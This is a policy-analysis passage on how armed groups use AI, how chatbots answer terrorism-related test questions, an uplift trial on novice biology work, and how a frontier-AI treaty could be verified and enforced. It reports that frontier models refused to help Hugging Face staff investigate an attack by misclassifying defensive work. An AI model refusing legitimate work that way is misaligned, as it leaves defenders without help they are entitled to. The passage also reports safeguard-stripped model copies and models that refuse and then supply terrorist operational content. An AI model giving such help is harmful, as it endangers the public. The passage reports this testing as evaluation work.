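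Armed groups are also more cautious about technology than people tend to assume. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 report from the American think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian point out that a failed experiment can waste scarce money or expose a network to the police. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Groups usually adopt a technology after businesses or governments have shown that it works, as the Islamic State did with social media.

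The easiest way to get AI is an ordinary account with a commercial chatbot, but the company can refuse requests, keep logs and close the account. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids these controls. It also doesn't have to remove the safeguards itself. In late September 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

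A state sponsor could also supply AI tools. CSIS thinks Iran might use AI to help its allies find weaknesses in their targets and spread disinformation. But sponsors prefer to give help they can deny, and they may not want a group to develop abilities they didn't expect. CSIS therefore thinks sponsors are unlikely to help with catastrophic attacks.

### What groups have done with AI so far

Most documented use of AI by armed groups is for propaganda. By November 2023, researchers had found about 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from violent extremists, including images linked to Hezbollah and Hamas, according to DailyAI's *New report reveals how generative AI is being harnessed by terrorists* (2023). Hezbollah also has drones and precision-guided weapons, but the public evidence of its AI use is mostly about propaganda.

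Asia Times reports that Islamic State supporters circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. *Making nightmares into reality* (Klepper, 2025) describes how the Islamic State has also made fake recordings of its leaders reciting scripture. According to the United Nations, al-Shabaab, al-Qaida's Somali affiliate, used AI to translate its messages into several languages.

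Groups also teach their supporters to use AI. An al-Qaida-linked outlet published a guide to chatbots in 2024. In June 2025 the Islamic State's Afghan branch told readers of its English-language magazine that learning about AI was a religious duty for every Muslim. It later withdrew the religious claim, reportedly after other jihadis ridiculed it, but kept the practical advice. Supporters on the messaging app Telegram have split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026).

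There is less evidence that any of this brings in recruits. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, found little sign that terrorist material online had surged or that AI-made propaganda appealed to its audience more than conventional propaganda. Even among British far-right groups, which use AI images more freely than jihadis do, only about 2 per cent of posts on X in early 2025 contained AI-generated content.

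Attackers have begun to use chatbots for research and planning. In the clearest case involving an established group, Indian investigators allege that a cell associated with al-Qaida used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about explosives before a car bombing in Delhi killed 11 people in November 2025. DW reports that attackers or plotters in several other countries, including the United States, Israel and Austria, used AI for planning, surveillance or propaganda. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers used to get advice and encouragement from militants in conflict zones over social media, and that some now turn to chatbots instead.

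The evidence on drones is weaker. Researchers believe al-Qaida's affiliate in Mali has used AI to help modify its drones, but Asia Times calls the evidence indirect.

### Better at the same things

CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It expects lone attackers and small cells to become somewhat more competent, but sophisticated attacks to increase little, since those also depend on trust, money and experience. Wells reached a similar view. He examined public cases and found none in which AI gave an attacker an ability that would have been hard to get another way. He also found that organised criminals had taken up AI faster than terrorists and made clear gains in fraud.

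Others are more alarmed. A report by the Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors jihadist media, described a "new era of terrorism", according to *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (Swindle, 2025). GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI developers concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and rogue AI, and give too little weight to terrorism. It notes that the Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for planning attacks as well as for propaganda. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), a press release from the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, describes a tracker that lists more than 30 cases of terrorism or other mass violence in which AI was used for operational help. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths.

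These accounts are good evidence that armed groups are interested in AI and that attackers use it, but they don't show that the attackers needed it. As more people use chatbots for everyday tasks, more attackers will too, so a rise in cases could just reflect wider chatbot use. Dass expects more attacks that involve AI in some way, but doesn't think AI will make attacks more successful.

The sceptics' evidence shows that AI has changed terrorism little so far. But it comes from court cases and propaganda, which tend to reflect the models of a year or more earlier, so it is a poor guide to what much better models would do. A downloaded chatbot without safeguards is also cheap, simple and private, qualities that have always attracted terrorists to a technology.

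### What models will tell a would-be attacker

Tech Against Terrorism's July 2026 test was the first designed specifically around terrorist misuse. The organisation asked 27 models almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist cases and graded whether each answer gave more help than a web search would. DW reports that 32 per cent of the answers were usable, though it gives the number of questions as more than 2,300. The models refused 57 per cent of the questions outright. In another 15 per cent of cases, they began by refusing but then supplied the content.

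The testers asked each question once, in English and without follow-up, and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list. They regard 32 per cent as a minimum, since a real user could keep trying. But the test measured what a model provided, not whether anyone could have acted on it.

Two of the models in the average were modified copies without safeguards, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model got the same number of questions, and all the answers from those two were usable, the average for the other 25 was about 27 per cent. Models refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons.

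Of the four big commercial chatbots, Claude scored highest with 98 out of 100, followed by Gemini (90), ChatGPT (86) and Grok (83). LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports that the scores are not directly comparable because the testers used a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the lightest consumer setting of the others.

A larger second edition in October tested 162 models on 627 questions, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026) reports that the standard models gave usable answers to between 1.9 and 16.9 per cent of questions on average, depending on how the testers presented the questions, while 13 modified models answered between 87 and 92 per cent. The standard models did much better than the July average, but the questions and the selection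 of models had changed, so this doesn't show that companies had improved their safeguards.

An open-weight model's refusals are a weak protection because standard and modified models differ so much. One of Meta's small models scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 without its safeguards. Modified copies of popular models appear online less than three days after release on average. Yet CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using these modified models, apart from one extremist chatbot. A self-described National Socialist had modified the model and was selling access to it.

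### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

The fear that AI could let a small group kill on an enormous scale is mainly about biological weapons. Few people have both the skill to make such a weapon and the wish to use one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Amodei's worry that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

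The best test of this so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against misuse switched off. Everyone worked without instruction, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

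The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success on the core tasks that experts and forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |

So few people finished that the result is very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

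Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and were more likely than those without it to complete 21 of the 22 individual steps tracked. AI therefore probably helped a little, and a very large effect is unlikely.

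It may have helped so little partly because people learned less from reading instructions than from watching someone do the work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. But SecureBio and RAND researchers who analysed the chat transcripts also found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better models would make fewer of these mistakes, even if they couldn't teach hand skills.

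Written tests show a much larger effect. Britain's AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI also says that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, which conflicts with a simple reading of the trial.

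*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on computer-based tasks. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent and expert virologists scored 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. Novices apparently got much less from the models than the models could provide, and this gap may shrink as AI systems do more of the work without prompting.

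The trial used the frontier models of mid-2025. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, so anyone could probably download models of similar general ability by the spring of 2026. The trial is therefore better evidence of what armed groups can already get than of what current frontier models could do for them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

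### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed. An armed group would have to get those itself, then produce, store and spread the weapon. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if seven steps must all succeed and each has a 50 per cent chance, the plan has less than a 1 per cent chance of working.

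Help with a single step would hardly change that, but if AI raised the chance of success at every step 1.4-fold, to 70 per cent, the whole plan would have about an 8 per cent chance. The gains in the trial didn't multiply in this way, though. The estimated gain for the three core tasks together was about 1.3-fold, no larger than for one typical task, perhaps because the same capable people tended to succeed at all of them.

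The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much can go wrong even for a group that has far more than information. It had trained scientists, plenty of money, its own buildings and obedient members, and for years the police largely left it alone. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a CNAS study.

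The cult's biological programme failed. From 1990 it tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax and spread them in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died. Its anthrax came from a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Its chemists did better, but the plant they built to make tonnes of sarin leaked and never reached full production. They made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid, and it was impure. The leadership also spread its efforts over many other schemes, from manufacturing rifles to looking for uranium in Australia.

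A good AI adviser might have caught some of the cult's scientific mistakes, so its failures are only partly reassuring. But advice would not have given it a working plant or hidden the work from police who were looking. Governments can also restrict materials without restricting AI. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

The groups with the most resources may have the least reason to start an epidemic. CSIS argues that even the Islamic State has supporters it would not want an epidemic to kill. CSIS worries more about cults and about individuals who want society to collapse. Such people usually have far less money and expertise than Aum did, so they would depend more on any help AI could give.

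### Delaying the frontier and delaying its spread

Armed groups get their best private models from companies that publish weights, so slowing frontier development should also slow the groups, unless a developer outside the agreement keeps advancing. Suppose American companies reach a dangerous capability in month 0, and a Chinese company would publish an equally capable model in month 6. The table shows what different kinds of restraint would do.

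| | First companies have it | Anyone can download it | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| American companies take 4 months longer | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| American and Chinese companies both take 4 months longer | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 months |
| Nobody slows down, but Chinese companies hold back the weights for 6 months | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 months |

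The second row is the strongest argument for speed, but it is somewhat too pessimistic because Chinese companies would probably slow down a little too if they had less to copy. When both countries slow down, the head start stays the same, but the danger arrives four months later. Those months are still useful for defences that don't need the new model, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

Defenders can't always use the leading models, though. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the most advanced closed models refused to help its staff investigate because they misclassified the work as an attack. The staff used Chinese open-weight models instead, Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite told CBS News. Giving vetted defenders access to the leading models would fix this without speeding up development. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity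 Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google DeepMind is looking to give the lab trusted access to its models.

The value of a few months' head start also depends on the threat. A software company can send out a fix within days of finding a weakness, though many customers install it late. Developing and producing a vaccine usually takes much longer. A six-month head start could therefore protect many computer networks but would do less against a new pathogen. In biology, keeping the capability away from attackers matters more than defenders reaching it first.

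Armed groups therefore weaken the case for a slowdown by one country or a coalition of democracies, because neither can stop a Chinese company from publishing its models. They don't affect the case for slowing down to avoid loss of control, since that danger arises inside the companies. They strengthen the case for delaying release, as long as nobody else publishes an equally capable model.

Armed groups also give Washington and Beijing a shared reason to agree on limits. The Islamic State claimed a December 2022 attack on a Kabul hotel popular with Chinese business people, so Beijing too has reason to keep dangerous models from such groups. Governments also have legal duties to keep weapons of mass destruction away from them. An agreement that covered only American and Chinese companies would leave out developers such as France's Mistral, which also publishes model weights.

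Limits on publishing model weights address armed groups most directly, but they would take useful tools away from researchers and defenders. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to make safeguards harder to remove, and public repositories to ban copies without them. It does not ask for a slowdown or an end to open-weight releases. Jernite argues that a model without safeguards is not necessarily harmful, and that some of Tech Against Terrorism's proposals are incompatible with open research. Banning modified copies from public repositories would make them harder to find, but people could still share them privately or make their own.

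Governments cannot recall models that are already public, so a limit on frontier AI could only keep armed groups from capabilities that no open-weight model yet has. The longer governments take to agree on a limit, the less it can keep from them.

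## Whether a secret AI project could be detected

A government that agreed to limit frontier AI would want to know whether its rival was complying. Its inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to monitor known data centres, find undeclared ones, and check that researchers were not working on forbidden methods. A country that wanted to cheat would do so in whichever of these areas its rival monitored least well.

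Most proposals for detecting secret AI projects focus on chips, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

### Checking declared data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The layers are largely independent, so one may detect a violation that another misses.

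| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Each side has to trust the chip's supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers have yet to solve several technical and security problems |
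| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard the chips worked | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

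Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews soon, and they already spy on each other. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters will be able to evade chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress.

The operator would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would repeat a sample of that work on computers both sides trusted. They would then use the sensors' power readings to check whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, leaving 3 per cent of chip time unexplained would be equivalent to leaving 300 chips unexplained all year. At peak speed, those chips could perform about 10²⁵ calculations in that time, ten times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

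Six layers of detection may give less protection than they appear to, because some could fail together. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation within a year. If all six are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. But whistleblowing, interviews and, to some extent, spying rely on somebody in the project talking, so a government that keeps its staff loyal might defeat all three. If those three were the only layers and they succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 30 per cent.

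Verification technology is developing slowly. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most methods needed years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. It finds that governments can already use physical inspections, power monitoring and trade data, but that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including chips that meter their own use, are still in development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a network tap.

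Researchers still expect progress if governments pay for it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify limits on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that operators could quickly add to existing data centres.

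Until then, inspectors could make up for much of the missing technology if they had enough access. They could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, each group of 128 chips could have fast connections within it but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions but not for a large training run spread over many groups. Inspectors could check this without reading any code.

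A complete shutdown is much harder to negotiate than an agreement that lets companies keep using their chips for some purposes, but it is easier to verify because inspectors only have to confirm that the power is off.

### Counting the world's chips

Inspectors can only monitor data centres they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that if violations came to need less compute, finding hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail. They are more confident about tracking new chips, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

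The chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by Epoch AI, which matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

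Studies of secret projects often consider a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which at peak speed could match the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 4 in about two months. To rule out even one such cluster by counting chips alone, inspectors would have to account for the world's chips to within about 0.5 per cent. The present uncertainty is about 5 per cent, or roughly a million chips, which would be enough for ten of these clusters if each chip were as powerful as an H100.

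Universities, small cloud companies and government departments probably own many of the missing chips, so their number doesn't mean that ten secret clusters exist. A secret project would also have to collect a tenth of them without anyone noticing. The chips vary in power too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, one recent Google chip has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s, while older chips have less than one H100.

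The figure of one million could also be too low. Epoch AI's figure for China excludes smuggled chips, which its *Geopolitics of AI* puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Some of these may be among the million, but others may be recorded as belonging to whoever first bought them. Ownership records also don't show where a chip is. Epoch has located the data centres that house only about 15 per cent of the world's chips, though it was looking only for the largest data centres. A government could secretly take chips from a company that is on record as owning them, so a hidden cluster could exceed Koopmanschap and Barten's million.

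A treaty would make the count of chips more accurate because members would have to declare their chips, and inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records. If new chips went only to monitored sites, a secret project would also struggle to replace its chips as they wore out. The count would be least reliable for chips made in China, since the sales records would also come from China.

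### Finding hidden data centres

How easily outsiders can find a data centre depends mostly on its size. Large ones need distinctive cooling equipment, which satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer in which software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images, and missed all four of the smaller ones. This was only one test, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

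The table shows how long each size of data centre would take, at peak speed, to reach two proposed limits on training compute. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would ban them only above 10²⁷.

| H100-equivalents | Can outsiders find it if nobody hides it? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
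| 100,000 | Yes | about 3 hours | about 4 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly, by satellite | about a day | about 3 years |
| 1,000 | With difficulty, since it looks like many other commercial buildings | about 12 days | about 32 years |
| 100 | Probably not, since it fits in a shipping container | about 4 months | about 300 years |

Satellites could help a great deal to enforce a limit of 10²⁷, since a cheat would need a large data centre to break it within a useful time, but they would do little to enforce a limit of 10²⁴, which a single container of chips could break in a few months. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then in a little over six years a run of 10²⁴ will achieve what a run of 10²⁷ achieves today. Any agreement that lasted that long would have to lower its limit as algorithms improved, and each reduction would make the agreement harder to check.

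Outsiders can use satellites without the other country's permission. Aircraft give closer views but need access to its airspace, and electricity records are useful only if the power companies cooperate. A government hiding a data centre would probably refuse both. Even with full cooperation, inspectors would have many sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out some in China. They also cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power that 100 H100s would draw.

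All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. A government could put it underground, disguise it as a factory, or divide the project among several smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that outsiders could not confidently rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. Splitting the project across distant sites would also slow training and require more people to keep the secret.

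Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a well-resourced state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that the site would be expensive and very hard to maintain. They think a state cheating on a treaty would be more likely to hide a data centre on land.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret buildings, partly because better methods for spreading training over many sites would make each site smaller. This fits the figures above, since chips are easiest to find when they leave the factory. But tracking can't recover chips that went missing before it started. The team behind AI 2040, a scenario that includes an international slowdown, had differing intuitions about how secret projects would fare, and says in *Additional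 Research for Plan A* that it is still substantially uncertain.

### Checking research

A limit on training runs does not stop people from finding better algorithms, which is why the draft treaty would also ban some research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers how governments could check such a ban. He expects three types of violator:

- Secret state projects, which are very good at security and may have data centres that inspectors don't know about.
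- Established organisations such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which are highly capable but generally obey the law.
- Rogue academics and small groups, who may act out of conviction but would probably make slow progress unless they found a fundamentally new approach.

Algorithm research can use very few chips. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so researchers could have developed those innovations without any monitored chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

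But a discovery made on eight chips is of limited use to someone who has no others. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale, and then need many more chips to train a powerful model. Scher proposes that inspectors check the code for training runs on monitored chips for methods that nobody had used before the ban. A violator could then use its discoveries only on hidden chips, so an accurate chip count would make a research ban easier to enforce.

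Few people have the skills for frontier AI research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people and investors avoid illegal work. He calls this estimate speculative, and it applies least to secret state projects, whose staff would be working on government orders.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help. At known companies, he favours automated checks, such as an AI system that reads code and alerts inspectors only when it finds something suspicious. Governments could also place auditors in the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. For secret projects, he thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be most effective. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent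 of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, plus asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

Automated research would make these methods less effective. While people do most of the work, a secret project needs skilled staff, any of whom might reveal it. If AI systems could do that work, the project would need only chips, a capable model and a few people to run them. Governments that want to check research therefore have a reason to reach an agreement before automation gets that far.

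Scher also warns that, without careful safeguards, governments could use some of these mechanisms to suppress legitimate research or political opposition.

### What inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections are the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to show that a country is complying, but what they see may also help its rival attack or overtake it. Two countries may therefore fail to agree on limits that would benefit both.

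In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection operation to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Governments that know this history have a reason to keep inspectors out even if they have nothing banned to hide.

Inspectors in an American data centre might learn how a company trains its models, or get a chance to steal the weights. Chinese companies already save months by copying American ones, so a leak through an inspection could shorten the lead that the agreement was meant to protect. China would worry that a list of its data centres could be used to target them in a war, and that an honest declaration would reveal which chips it had obtained in breach of American export controls. It would be unlikely to make that declaration unless Washington promised not to punish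 it for those breaches.

Engineers hope to avoid the trade-off with devices that report only whether a country is following the rules. A network tap, for example, could check traffic against the declared work without showing the traffic to anyone. But both countries would have to trust the device, and each would suspect the other of building in a secret way to read or falsify its results. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to examine the designs and to share small, secure computing clusters for analysing the data.

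How much access inspectors need depends on the rule. They need some access to a model to confirm that it has passed safety tests, but to confirm that a group of chips is switched off or has only a slow outside connection, they need access to the building and not the code. An early agreement could start with rules about chips while engineers worked on the devices. It would still reveal where the data centres were, though satellites can already find most of the large ones.

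### Whether closed societies are harder to check

Verification that relies on people reporting violations is harder in authoritarian states. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would risk prison, and the authorities could punish relatives who stayed behind. A Chinese newspaper could not safely publish the story either. Asylum and large rewards would help some people, but only those who could get a message out. The Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat had been running for about 15 years when the defection of Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, revealed its scale.

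Outsiders have sometimes discovered secret nuclear plants before they were working. Iran began building its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2000, and an exile opposition group exposed it in August 2002. Syria began building a nuclear reactor near al-Kibar in about 2001, and American intelligence confirmed what it was in 2007. Nuclear plants take years to build, which gave outsiders time to find both.

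Secret projects can go undetected in open societies too. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, but most Americans knew nothing about it until the United States bombed Hiroshima. Soviet spies knew about it earlier. The National Security Agency secretly collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden gave journalists the evidence in 2013.

Political openness matters less for physical evidence. Satellites can photograph Chinese data centres as easily as American ones. China's dependence on foreign chips even makes it easier to check, because the sellers keep records outside its control, but those records will cover fewer of its chips as Huawei makes more of them. China is also less closed than North Korea, and researchers at CNAS and the Jamestown Foundation have learned a good deal about its military's use of AI from procurement records and published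 papers.

These differences would make negotiations harder. Beijing can learn about American projects from building permits, court cases and newspapers, so the same number of inspections would leave Washington knowing less about Chinese projects than Beijing knew about American ones. Washington would probably ask for more access, and Beijing would probably object that the terms were unequal.

### Finding it in time

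No verification system could catch every violation, and arms control has never required that. When the US Senate considered the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, Paul Nitze, an adviser to Ronald Reagan, said verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. For frontier AI, the equivalent test is whether a government would discover a secret project before the project caught up with the leading ones.

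A secret project would usually be slow, because it would have far fewer chips than a leading company had before the agreement. Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a project with a quarter of a leading company's compute would work at half its speed. If American companies stopped when the agreement began and China started a secret project from seven months behind, the project would need 14 months to catch up. The table also assumes, for illustration, that the United States has a 50 per cent chance of discovering the project in any given year.

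| Secret project's compute, compared with a leading company's | Months to close a 7-month lead | Chance of discovery by then | Chance of discovery at least 6 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 14 | 55% | 37% |
| One tenth | 22 | 72% | 61% |
| One twenty-fifth | 35 | 87% | 81% |

A secret project needs more chips to catch up quickly, and more chips are easier to find. A smaller project takes longer, so the other side has more time to find it. The last column matters most if the United States needs six months to respond. The chances of detection would be much lower if discovery usually took years, as it did in Syria. If the chance of discovery were only 50 per cent every three years, the project with a quarter of a leading company's compute would have a 76 per cent chance of catching up undetected.

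Square-root scaling may not hold for very small projects, and a project with too few chips could not train a frontier model at all. But a project that automated its research might speed up over time, and one that stole a leading model's weights could catch up immediately. An agreement on chips would therefore work much better if companies also protected their weights.

Cheating would matter less under a milder agreement. If American companies slowed to half speed instead of stopping, a secret project also running at half speed would never catch up, but everyone would reach dangerous capabilities sooner than under a full stop.

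China would need to find an American violation faster than the United States would need to find a Chinese one. A secret American project would start at or ahead of the frontier, so it would have no gap to close and would extend the American lead from its first day. Beijing would have to decide how much larger an American lead it could safely accept, and insist on inspections that could find a project before the lead grew that large.

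## What could be done about a state that cheats or stays out

A government that discovers a secret AI project still has to stop it before it catches up, and may have only months to do so. A sanction that takes two years to work would be too slow. Some sanctions would also hurt a country's ordinary AI companies while the hidden data centre kept running.

### Cutting off chips and the machines that make them

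Most proposals start with withholding chips. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, an American think tank, explains in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that the effect depends on where the chips are. Washington can at any moment cut off Chinese companies' access to chips they rent abroad. It can stop exporting chips, but it loses control over each one it sells. It has very little influence over chips that China makes itself.

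A secret project would probably own its chips, because cloud providers keep records of their customers. An export ban would then stop the project from adding more chips but would not take away the ones it had. In an open race, that would still be a serious penalty, because each new frontier model needs more compute. But if an agreement has stopped everyone else from advancing the frontier, the cheat may be able to reach it with the chips it already has.

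Withholding chipmaking machines works even more slowly but could matter more in the end. Chinese chipmakers depend on foreign machines for lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon with light. ASML can't sell China its most advanced machines but still sells it some older ones, which use deep ultraviolet light. Dean Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a US House committee that China relies on these older machines for all its advanced AI chips and for the fast memory those chips need. He said that some Chinese companies may buy the machines to make simple chips, but that the machines end up in storage or on more advanced production lines.

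Brown estimates that China imported about 90 of these machines a year in 2024 and 2025, almost two-thirds of ASML's exports of the type. He doesn't expect China to make good enough machines of its own in large numbers until the 2030s. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop sales to China and servicing there. The Programmable Mutter newsletter post *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* says the bill would also cover the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Only the limit on servicing would affect machines already in Chinese factories.

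According to Brown, China's existing stock of those machines could make only about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035, even if China used it for nothing else. If imports continued at the recent rate, China might come close to parity within ten years. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) warns that the same machines could print millions of high-end chips and give Huawei a "sanction-proof pathway" to near-frontier chips, though at a much higher cost than TSMC's. Both estimates can be right, since a tenth of American output could be millions of chips. That would not be enough to win an open race, but a secret project with 100,000 chips would need only a small share of it.

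*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how much stricter controls would achieve. It compares a deal-making approach, in which Chinese companies rent American compute through the big American cloud companies, with strict enforcement against smuggling, unregulated renting and sales of H200 chips. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies.

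| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By 2030 the ratio depends more on China's own factories than on American policy. Strict enforcement more than triples it if those factories do badly, but raises it only from 3 to 5 if they do well. China might also find other ways to make good chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* calls it a fallacy to assume that China must follow the same technological path as the United States.

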